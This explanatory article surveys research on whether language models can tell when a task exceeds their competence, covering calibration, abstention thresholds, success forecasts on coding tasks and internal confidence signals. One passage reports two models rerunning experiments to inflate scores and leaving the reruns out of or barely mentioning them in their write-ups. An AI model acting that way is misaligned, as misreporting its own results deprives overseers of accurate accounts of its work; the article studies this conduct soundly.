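# Whether Language Models Can Recognise When They Are Outside Their Competence

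## What it means for a model to be outside its competence

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text. Companies sell these models as assistants and as agents, which can run commands, edit files and search the web for a user. A model learns some things better than others in training, and its training data ends at some date. Users mostly don't know where the gaps are, and wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as right ones. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model can identify the tasks it is likely to fail, and whether it then does anything about them.

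Suppose a mail-order firm has a Python program that prints address labels from its customer list. The program depends on pandas, a popular library for handling tables of data, and the firm asks a coding agent to move it to pandas 3.1.0. *What’s new in 3.1.0* (2026), the developers' list of changes, gives the release date as 22 October 2026. The agent runs on Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* puts that model's training cutoff (the date after which its training data contains little or nothing) at June 2026, four months before the release. Most of what the model learned about pandas still holds. But one setting for reading files now turns the zip code 02139 into the number 2139 without any error message, so an upgrade written from memory could appear to work and still print labels with wrong zip codes.

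*Competence* means a model's probability of success on a given kind of task, in a given setting, with given tools. The *deployment context* is the setting in which someone uses the model, including the subject matter, tools, date, state of the world and instructions. The definition of competence includes tools because they can change whether a task is within a model's competence. With web access, the agent can open the release notes, which include a warning about zip codes. This raises its chance of success without any change to the model.

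Without the notes, we have good reason to expect models to make mistakes. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reviews earlier measurements in which models' accuracy on version-specific code fell for recent releases that their training data barely covered. On one set of 116 Python problems, each tied to a particular library version, OpenAI's GPT-4o found a correct solution within ten tries only 39.9% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about today's models, but the cause, missing training data, affects any model with a training cutoff.

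A *context shift* is a difference between the deployment context and the conditions that training prepared the model for. In the pandas upgrade, the tools changed. The subject can also be unfamiliar, as when the firm asks the same agent to check a customs calculation for a country whose rules hardly appear in its training data. Or the task can depend on a *drifted fact*, which is a fact whose correct answer has changed since the cutoff, as when the postal service raises its rates in August and the agent fills in the old ones.

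Noticing a shift is only a clue that competence is low. Many programs need no changes for pandas 3.1, and the agent will upgrade those without difficulty. It may also fail at a hard problem in a field that its training data covered thoroughly. Because competence is a probability, no natural line separates "inside" from "outside". Where to draw the line depends on how much a success is worth and how much harm a failure does.

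### Signal, report, decision, action

The question predates today's language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, discussed how a system could recognise and handle an environment unlike the one it had learned in. One of its examples was a speech recogniser that trains on clean recordings and does badly on noisy ones, but stays highly confident. The goal was a system that often performs well in the new conditions and "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

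"Knows" covers a good deal there. For the firm's agent to handle the upgrade properly, four things have to go right:

- **Signal.** Something inside the model has to differ between tasks it will get right and tasks it will get wrong, for instance a pattern in its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text.
- **Report.** What the model states has to match that signal: "version 3.1 is newer than my training data."
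- **Decision.** The agent has to choose a sensible response, such as reading the release notes, asking the firm or declining.
- **Action.** What the agent then does has to follow the decision. If it decides to ask first, it must leave the files alone until an answer comes.

Psychologists have long made a similar distinction between monitoring one's own thinking and controlling it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adopts this distinction and cautions that the evidence for the two is not equally strong, and that a model may contain information about the quality of its answer without reliably acting on it.

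Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) make the most careful attempt to separate these stages in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and measured confidence both by the probability the model put on its chosen option and by a separately requested rating in words. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time, and its choices tracked the confidence measured earlier, switching from abstaining to answering at about 77%. To test whether confidence causes the decision to abstain, they edited the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when its activations were pushed towards low confidence and on 7.0% when they were pushed towards high confidence.

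So these models had a confidence signal and their decisions to abstain depended on it, but their reports lost some of the information. The confidence ratings they gave in words separated right answers from wrong ones less well than their output probabilities did, and their activations held more information than either. The decision to abstain was also sensitive to the wording of the instructions. When Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain below a stated confidence, the wording that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%. On the same questions, thirteen of twenty paraphrases got Gemma to abstain more than 80% of the time when the required confidence was 100%. All of this concerns multiple-choice trivia, where a model can abstain with a single character. A long coding task has many more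 points where the signal could be lost or fail to affect the decision.

In real conversations, in almost exactly the firm's situation, a model has mentioned a limit on its knowledge without deciding to act on it. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes six conversations in which users asked a chatbot for code that worked with the latest version of a library. In three of them, the model mentioned its training cutoff but gave suggestions anyway. In two of the others, the user seems to have struggled to get the code running, and one eventually blamed an outdated version.

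A newer model, GPT-5.4, fails in a related way when it plans for a robot. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) categorised the cases in which the model went ahead instead of abstaining. In 287 of them, it planned to search for an object it could not see, then wrote the remaining steps as though the search had succeeded. The coding equivalent is a plan that starts with "check the release notes" and then assumes what the notes say.

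A clean failure of the action stage is harder to find. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, walk through a maze drawn in text. They describe three moves in which the model chose a direction that it correctly reported as blocked when asked separately. They also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points across 1,276 decisions and made it choose immediately. By the last of these points, the forced choice always matched the real move, so the failure probably came before the action stage, between what the model could report and what it decided. Three moves also show only that this can happen, not how often. An action failure proper would occur if the firm's agent decided to wait for an answer while a test script it had started a minute earlier was already overwriting the customer file.

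### Other reasons to stop

Models also decline requests, or should, for reasons other than competence. One way to tell these reasons apart from a lack of competence is to imagine a human expert on pandas 3.1 in the agent's place, with the same files and the same request. If the expert would finish the job, the agent's problem was competence. If the firm asks exactly how many labels it will print in 2031, the expert can't say either, because the question is unanswerable. If the firm asks for the labels to be made "better", the expert would need to ask what it has in mind, because the request is ambiguous. If someone asks for the customer list to be sent to a stranger, the expert could do it but should refuse.

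A lack of competence needs a different remedy from an ambiguous or forbidden request. Passing the task to a stronger model or a specialist helps when the model lacks competence. When a request is ambiguous, whoever made it has to clarify it. A forbidden request is not allowed even if the model is certain to succeed.

Models confuse different reasons why a task may be infeasible. *Line of Duty* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) lists eleven such reasons, including insufficient expertise, missing context, vagueness, malicious intent and a subject beyond the training cutoff. Kale and Nadadur had five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write tasks the models judged feasible or infeasible and later attempt them. For three of the five, the most common confusion was mistaking missing context for a limit on their own ability. The study measures consistency more than accuracy, because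 it compares each model's judgements with its own earlier ones, and no outside judge determined which tasks were actually infeasible.

A request can be both ambiguous and outside a model's competence. For a model with a June training cutoff, "Use the latest version" could mean the latest version in its training data or the latest one today, and the second may be outside its competence. A benchmark that only counts refusals can't distinguish ambiguity from lack of competence, so it will give credit to a model that refuses for the wrong reason.

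### Calibration and discrimination

To decide well, an agent needs to estimate its chances of success, preferably before it starts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) calls this *in-advance confidence*, as opposed to confidence in an answer the model has already written. Such estimates can be good or bad in two separate ways.

*Calibration* is agreement between a model's stated probabilities of success and how often it succeeds. A calibrated model should complete about 70% of the tasks it rates at 0.7. *Overconfidence* is the amount by which average predicted success exceeds actual success. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks the model will complete than to tasks it will fail. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly picked success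 got a higher rating than a randomly picked failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

Suppose two models have the same competence but different estimates, and each is given 100 upgrade tasks, 50 of which it can solve. A success adds 1 point and a failure subtracts 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 50 solvable tasks | 0.9 | 0.5 |
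| Confidence on the other 50 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average confidence | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Actual success rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overconfidence | 35 points | 0 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected earnings | 0 | 0 |

There are 2,500 ways to pair a solvable task with an unsolvable one. Model A ranks every pair correctly and Model B ties on all of them, yet neither makes any money. At these stakes, an attempt is profitable on average when the chance of success is above one half. Model A's confidence is above one half on every task, so it attempts them all, wins 50 and loses 50. Model B is calibrated but cannot tell one task from another, so on average half of the tasks it picks will fail.

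Model A is much easier to fix. Its past results show that it succeeded when it gave a rating of 0.9 and failed when it gave 0.8, so anyone who has them can tell it to attempt only what it rates above 0.85. It then earns 50, the maximum possible. No such instruction helps Model B. Kumaran and colleagues note that temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant, improves calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged. GPT-4o's scores needed dividing by 4.1, a large correction, although its AUROC was a respectable 0.90. Temperature scaling alone would not be enough for Model A, which also needs its log-odds shifted, because dividing the log-odds of 0.8 by a constant moves the probability towards 0.5 but never below it.

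A correction depends on a record of past results, so one worked out on pandas 2 upgrades may be wrong for 3.1. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that developers usually have plenty of labelled examples during training and few or none once the system is in use. A context shift therefore removes the evidence needed for a correction at the time when the correction matters most.

Barkan and colleagues ran nearly the same game with real models. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure, and chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of solving. A model that accepts or declines every contract earns nothing on average, while one that predicts its successes perfectly earns an average of 50 cents per contract. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but every model tested, up to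 GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overestimated its chances.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) argues that a model that accurately flags its errors is often more useful than one that gets more answers right but flags its errors less accurately. Suppose a model gains 1 point for each task it solves, loses 1 for each it fails, and scores 0 for each it declines. A model that can solve 70 of the 100 tasks and attempts them all scores 70 − 30 = 40. One that can solve only 50, and declines the rest, scores 50. If each failure loses 4 points instead of 1, the first model scores −50 and the second still scores 50.

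### When to attempt, abstain or escalate

The cut-off for an attempt follows from the stakes. Let *p* be the probability of success, *V* the gain from success and *L* the loss from failure, and let abstaining (declining to answer or act, and saying so) be worth 0. An attempt is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is more than 0 only if

*p* > *L* / (*V* + *L*).

Now add a person who can finish the task at cost *c*. To escalate, that is, to pass the question or decision to a person or a more capable system, is then worth *V* − *c*. The agent should attempt the task itself only if *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *V* − *c*. Adding *L* to both sides and dividing by *V* + *L* gives

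*p* > 1 − *c* / (*V* + *L*).

If a working upgrade is worth 1 to the firm, a batch of undeliverable parcels costs 4 and a developer's time costs 0.5, the agent on its own should attempt the upgrade only when *p* is above 0.8. With the developer available, that threshold rises to 0.9. At *p* = 0.85, an attempt is worth 0.25, which is better than abstaining but worse than the 0.5 from asking. Abstaining is never the best choice while help costs less than the task is worth. If *c* rises to equal *V*, the two thresholds meet at 0.8, and if *c* exceeds *V*, asking is no longer worth the money.

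The formula applies only if the person always succeeds. If the person succeeds with probability *q*, and the loss from a failure is unchanged, the threshold becomes *q* − *c* / (*V* + *L*). If a developer gets such upgrades right 95% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.85.

Higher stakes also change how the two models compare. With a loss of 4 and nobody to ask, Model B declines all 100 tasks and ends at 0, whereas a model with equally poor discrimination that rated every task at 0.85 would attempt them all and lose 150. Calibration without discrimination gains nothing here, but it prevents that loss. Model A now does perfectly by luck, because only its solvable tasks score above 0.8. The harm from overconfidence depends on whether it raises the estimate above the threshold.

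Often the agent can also raise *p* before committing itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested that a system in unfamiliar conditions might gather information or experiment where little is at stake. Suppose the firm's agent starts with *p* at 0.7, too low for an attempt, and reading the release notes raises it to 0.95. The attempt is then worth 0.75, or 0.70 after subtracting 0.05 for the reading, compared with 0.5 for calling the developer.

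## Forecasting success before and during a task

All of these calculations need a value for *p*, which the agent usually has to supply. Before the firm's agent opens a file, it has no work to check, only the request and whatever it learned in training about such tasks and about itself. In-advance confidence is therefore the most direct behavioural test of whether a model knows its limits. A researcher asks the model to forecast its success, lets it try the task, and compares the forecast with the result.

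Rating a finished answer is different from forecasting success. A model that has written a program can reread it, spot a missing step and lower its rating, much as it would with someone else's program. The rating may be accurate even if the model had no idea beforehand that it would fail. It also comes too late if the attempt does damage, for instance by overwriting a customer list. *TRIAGE* (2026), a benchmark in which models must commit to a plan before attempting any problem, adds a reason to withhold feedback during the test. A model that learns how it is doing may get a good result by changing course rather than through foresight.

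It is difficult to get a forecast from a model before it has solved the task, because many current models write hidden reasoning before they reply. On a short problem, they can work out the whole answer in that reasoning and then "predict" success. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) uses a prompt that requests a gut feeling between 0 and 1 and forbids calculation. Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning allowance to zero on short tasks, which is more reliable but also removes reasoning the model would normally use.

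A good forecast doesn't prove self-knowledge, because a model that can tell hard problems from easy ones will correctly predict many of its successes without knowing anything about itself in particular. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared forecasts across models, and its results suggest that the models share a mechanism for making them. This hardly matters to a firm using a model, since it can use a good forecast whatever mechanism produced it.

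### Short coding tasks

In the simplest of their three experiments, Barkan and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. They told each model not to solve the problem yet, warned it that a later failure would be a very costly mistake, and asked for its likelihood of success as a percentage. The model attempted the task in a separate run. The models were from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families.

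Every model overestimated its success rate, but most distinguished their successes from their failures better than chance, as measured by AUROC. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each increase in general ability, and AUROC seemed to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either measure. However, the Claude models' AUROC started low, and most of them still scored below several Llama and GPT models.

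Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a companion post, worked out what this much discrimination is worth in money. With the even odds and $1 stakes of the contract game, a model that accepts a share *a* of the contracts it can do and a share *b* of those it can't makes an average profit per contract of

½*a* − ½*b* = (*a* − *b*) / 2.

A perfect forecaster has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and earns 50 cents. GPT-4.1 gave every task a better than even chance of success, so a rule that took its forecasts at face value would accept every task and earn nothing. A cut-off of 0.97, chosen using its actual results, would earn about 10 cents, because *a* exceeded *b* by only about 20 percentage points. Fully correcting GPT-4.1's overconfidence would therefore have recovered about a fifth of the possible profit. The other 40 cents or so were out of reach because its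 forecasts didn't distinguish well enough between tasks it would complete and tasks it would fail.

### Nine contracts in a row

In the contract game, the models decided for themselves whether to accept each contract, whereas in the post the researchers applied the cut-off. The models could also learn from their results, because each contract stayed in context along with the model's decision, the code it submitted, the outcome and its running profit. The instructions stated that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be more careful.

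To give the models even odds of success on each contract, Barkan and colleagues took 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Nine contracts, each either solvable or unsolvable, can come in 2⁹ = 512 different orders. They used each order once and filled it with randomly chosen tasks of the right kind. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released later and tested on slightly adjusted sets. This design leaves out tasks that some models solve and others fail. On those tasks, a general sense of difficulty would not be enough, and a model would need to know its own limits.

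The models reacted very differently to failure. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of them, which is the right share, and its profit rose. Profits also rose sharply for the other Claude Sonnet models and for GPT-4.5, although Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than every Sonnet model. Every model remained overconfident. At the ninth contract, each still put its average chance of success above 50%, even though half of such tasks had failed up to then.

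Better discrimination explains little of the extra profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC did not improve over the nine contracts, and the other models that earned more improved only slightly. They earned more because they declined more contracts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the contracts are solvable. A model rates 60% of the solvable contracts at 0.95 and the rest at 0.85, and rates 40% of the unsolvable ones at 0.95 and the rest at 0.85, which gives an AUROC of 0.60. If it accepts anything above 0.8, it accepts every contract and earns nothing. If bad experiences then lower all its forecasts by 0.1, the ratings become 0.85 and 0.75. The model now accepts only half of the contracts, 60% of the solvable ones and 40% of the unsolvable ones, and earns 10 cents per contract offered. Its AUROC is still 0.60, so the profit comes from a ranking it already had, and it is still overconfident,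 with an average forecast of 0.8 against a true success rate of 0.5.

A cut-off of 0.8 may look odd in a game where anything above 0.5 is profitable on average. Real models did behave this way, and Barkan and colleagues asked whether it could still count as rational. They grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time and looked for a single forecast in each group that separated acceptances from refusals. Such a cut-off predicted nearly all the decisions. At the cut-off, a rational player must be indifferent between accepting and declining. If *u*(*w*) is the value that the player places on having *w* dollars, and *p* is the cut-off, then

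*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

Setting *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 fixes the other values. For example, with a cut-off of 0.8 at zero dollars, 0.8 + 0.2 · *u*(−1) = 0, so *u*(−1) = −4, and losing a dollar weighs four times as much as gaining one. For every model, these values rose steadily with wealth, as they should for anyone who prefers more money to less, and every model was risk-averse.

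The decisions therefore made sense given the forecasts, but the forecasts were wrong. The test is lenient, because the researchers inferred each model's attitude to risk from the same choices they were testing. A model that is averse to losses and a model that suspects its forecasts are too high will both decline a contract rated at 0.75, and the data can't distinguish between them. But a cut-off on the stated forecasts predicts nearly all the decisions, so the models do not seem to act on a better, unstated ranking of the contracts.

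### Forecasts while the work is under way

On a longer job, a model can start with a poor forecast and correct it as it learns what the job involves. Barkan and colleagues expected this to happen on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that each require an agent to fix a reported problem in an existing body of code. They allowed up to 70 tool calls per task, and after every call they asked the agent how likely it was to eventually succeed. They told the agent they would judge it more on the accuracy of these estimates than on its fixes. They let the models reason in this experiment because the tasks are too long to solve in hidden reasoning.

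Most of the ten models and settings did not improve as the researchers had expected. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Discrimination improved step by step for OpenAI's models, except for GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on. For the Sonnet models, it rose at first and then fell below its starting level, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would complete but later gradually rose on the tasks they would fail as well. Reasoning models did no better than the others on overconfidence or discrimination, and sometimes did worse.

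Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested forecasts made before, during and after a task, using the newer models GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which a fix changes 107 lines on average. One agent did the work, and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, the estimating agent could read the code but not run or change it. After 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it read the record of what the working agent had done so far. Once the patch was finished, the estimating agent reviewed it and was told either simply to judge it or to look for bugs first.

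| Overconfidence in percentage points (AUROC in brackets) | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 35 (0.62) | 77 (0.53) | 37 (0.64) |
| After 25% of the steps | 32 (0.53) | 65 (0.49) | 31 (0.62) |
| After 75% of the steps | 12 (0.53) | 45 (0.64) | −10 (0.52) |
| Plain review of the patch | 39 (0.58) | 55 (0.51) | 34 (0.55) |
| Review that looks for bugs | 26 (0.55) | 40 (0.57) | 20 (0.64) |

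The −10 for Claude means that its average estimate was 10 points below its actual success rate.

The paper's best-known result is that an agent predicted 77% success and achieved 22%. The agent was Gemini 3 Pro, and the prediction came from its plain reviews of finished patches. Its forecasts before the work were even worse, averaging 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task as more likely to succeed than another.

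Confidence fell during the work on 97% of tasks for Claude and 71% for GPT. This reduced overconfidence, and by the last checkpoint Claude was underestimating its chances. But confidence fell on successes and failures alike, and for Claude it fell slightly more on successes, so a drop was almost no help in predicting whether a task would succeed. Stopping the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have interrupted successful tasks about as often as failing ones.

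Confidence moved in opposite directions in the two studies, rising in Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models as they worked. The studies used different models and tasks, and they also differed in which agent made the assessment. In one, the working agent rated its own progress. In the other, a separate agent read an unfinished record, which may look unpromising simply because it doesn't yet contain the fix. Neither method gave Claude a dependable warning late in a task.

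Newer models have not obviously solved this. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 monitored about 200 agent runs for signs of failure or stagnation, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.57, no better than chance. A simple statistical model with the same information reached 0.62 for failures. The models were judging other agents' runs, so the results are only indirect evidence about the firm's agent. Without special training, a small model did no better on its own runs. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.58 for a 7-billion-parameter agent in three simulated environments.

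### Reviews of finished work

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, all three models had a lower AUROC in the plain review, where they could see the patch, than in their forecasts before the work. The differences are small and the intervals wide (0.50 to 0.75 for GPT's forecasts, 0.46 to 0.70 for its reviews), so seeing the patch did not clearly help. One case suggests why. The task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser, and the forecasting agent gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting that it had no way to look up. The reviewing agent saw a tidy patch with a plausible name in it and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

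The instruction to look for bugs worked against this tendency. In another case, a one-line fix for a library catalogue also failed. A plain reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that a later step would still drop the new field, and gave it a 25% chance.

Across all tasks, the instruction to look for bugs cut overconfidence by 13 to 15 points compared with the plain review. A model can become less overconfident by finding real faults or by lowering its ratings regardless of quality, so Kaddour and colleagues compared the changes on good and bad patches. GPT's ratings fell by almost the same amount on both, 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones. A correction fitted to past results would have reduced its overconfidence more effectively and at lower cost. Gemini's ratings fell by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad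 ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16, which looks like the result of finding real faults. With 100 tasks, the difference between good and bad patches is not statistically significant for either model. Looking for bugs also cost more than twice as much per task, $0.52 against $0.23.

An agent can also overstate its results even when it has the evidence against them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training technique, with 3,000 hours of GPU time each. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol's technique achieved 15% of the gain of a recent human method and Fable's achieved none. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable mentioned them only in passing.

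The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable described some of its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This recognition appeared in the model's reasoning but not in the report to the user. That failure is different from a bad forecast, and better calibration wouldn't fix it. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent, but in each case a person has to check the results.

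### Harder tasks and newer models

If a model's forecasts respond to difficulty, they should fall as tasks get harder. In October 2026, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary tested this in *Blind Spots* with tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. They compared GLM-5.2, a large open model, with two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model saw only the task description and gave five forecasts, which the researchers averaged. They measured the true success rate over up to 32 attempts per task, so a single lucky run has little effect.

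Overconfidence ranged from 13 to 38 points on the easier benchmark, TBLite, and from 15 to 41 on the harder one, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Adding these overconfidence figures to the corresponding success rates gives the approximate average forecasts.

| | TBLite: success | TBLite: forecast | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success | Terminal-Bench 2.1: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
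| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

The forecasts fell slightly less than performance did. Tmax-9B's success rate dropped by about 23 points and its forecast by about 21. So these models do respond to difficulty, but their forecasts start too high. The table also suggests why the large model, GLM-5.2, looks better calibrated. On TBLite, the three forecasts lie within 9 points of each other, while the success rates are 31 points apart. Most of GLM-5.2's advantage comes from succeeding more often, and it could lose that advantage on tasks it usually fails.

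Forecasts for individual tasks were sometimes accurate and sometimes far off. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. On another, both predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. Suvarna and colleagues don't report AUROC, but they give the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where 0 is perfect. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on TBLite. Forecasting its average success rate of 73% for every task would score 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. The firm would therefore do about as well using the model's average success rate, if it had one for tasks of this kind.

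The newest forecasts concern open problems in mathematics. On 12 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated, and had the model work on the other 87 until 1 September. Its forecasts for those 87 averaged 62%, which implies that it would settle about 54, but it settled 9 (10%).

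Solving 9 of the problems was remarkable in itself, and the model's forecasts ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. When it went wrong, it had often found a plausible way to reduce a problem to a simpler one and mistaken that for most of a proof. In the case of its most confident forecast, 90%, the simpler problem remained unsolved.

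The model chose its own problems here, so the 51-point gap is not comparable with the 13 to 41 points on terminal tasks. Any estimate contains some error, and the problems that a model rates above 50% will include a disproportionate number that it overrated. It would therefore solve fewer of them than it predicted, even if its estimates for all open problems were right on average. The AUROC is also based on only nine successes, some of which share an argument. Still, 51 points is a large gap for selection alone to explain, and an agent that picks its own tasks will face the same selection effect.

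### Whether the wording of the question is to blame

Models may sound overconfident only because of how researchers question them. People who train assistants reward helpful, willing answers, so "Can you do this?" may draw out a willing answer more than an estimate of the chance of success. If so, better wording should remove the apparent overconfidence.

Researchers have asked for these estimates in different ways. Barkan and colleagues warned of costly mistakes, told the models that past failures were a sign of overconfidence, and in the longest experiment asked for accuracy above all. Suvarna and colleagues used a single neutral sentence with no warnings. Kaddour and colleagues asked the models to look for faults. The average estimate was too high in all of these studies, except when Claude expressed late doubts partway through other work. Wording changed the estimates by up to 15 points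 in the bug hunt, but the gaps between estimated and actual success were often two or three times that size.

The contract game also counts against the objection, because accepting a contract is a decision with consequences, not just a choice of words. Models don't consistently favour their own work, either. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's 19 points higher than its own, and both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

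The objection is stronger for discrimination. A stated percentage seems to be a poor measure of what a model's output reveals. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), a coding agent's stated confidence predicted failure on SWE-Bench Verified with an AUROC of 0.57. A small second model, trained to imitate the agent and given only the agent's text, reached 0.77, and a method with access to the agent's internal probabilities reached 0.82. Both methods use work the agent has already begun, so they can't replace a forecast. But they show that an AUROC near 0.5 can result from how the model is asked, and that the agent's failures were more predictable than its ratings suggested.

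The information an agent has when it answers may matter more than how the question is phrased. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on Qwen3.5 models through four scientific tasks and varied how much information the agents received, from the bare task to a full recipe. More information improved both the results and the calibration, whereas asking the agents to verify their answers hardly changed how they checked their work. In 42% of the set-ups, the agent finished in some identical runs and not in others, which limits how accurate any forecast can be.

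## Unfamiliar subjects and the signals inside the model

Suppose the mail-order firm begins shipping to a country whose customs rules barely appear in its agent's training data, and asks the agent what duty a parcel will incur. The agent can produce a plausible figure whether or not it knows the rules. If the percentages that models state are a poor measure of how much relevant information they have, as they often were for coding tasks, the next step is to examine the models' activations. Nobody has graded the agent's past answers about this country's customs, so a signal in the activations helps the firm only if it was found using other subjects and still works on this one.

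### Training models to predict "I know"

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to estimate P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly. For each trivia question, they had the model write 30 answers, with some randomness so that the answers varied. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They then gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict the label from the question alone.

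On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. Kadavath and colleagues also tested it on other tasks and compared it with a version trained on trivia, arithmetic, last words and Python. Neither version's training included the mathematics word problems. For comparison, always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better).

| | AUROC: trivia training | AUROC: broader training | Brier: trivia training | Brier: broader training |
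|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The trivia-trained model's ranking of questions partly carried over to new tasks, but its calibration often did not. In arithmetic, it ranked questions very well, yet its Brier score was not much better than that from always predicting 50%. On the last-word task, it gave almost everything a low P(IK) and scored far worse than always predicting 50%.

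These errors were mostly underconfidence, whereas coding agents are mostly overconfident. With broader training, the estimates for the word problems went from mostly too low to too high. The firm therefore can't correct an estimate on a new subject by subtracting a standard amount, because it doesn't know in advance whether the estimate will be too high or too low.

P(IK) also changed with material in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model gave itself an 18% chance of answering correctly. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame above the question, it gave 78%, although it had trained only on bare questions. An estimate of competence should rise in this case, because the article makes a correct answer more likely. But misleading hints partly distorted the estimate. On the word problems, P(IK) was lower with hints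 that led to a wrong answer than with good hints, but only irrelevant hints, taken from other problems, lowered it compared with giving no hint.

As with the coding forecasts, a high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was 5 to 7 points higher on the questions only it could answer than on those only the other could. The estimates therefore contained a little information specific to each model, which may or may not amount to introspection.

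### Familiar names, unfamiliar facts

P(IK) needed special training, but in *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal that models already have. They asked small open models (two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time, and searched for features active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones.

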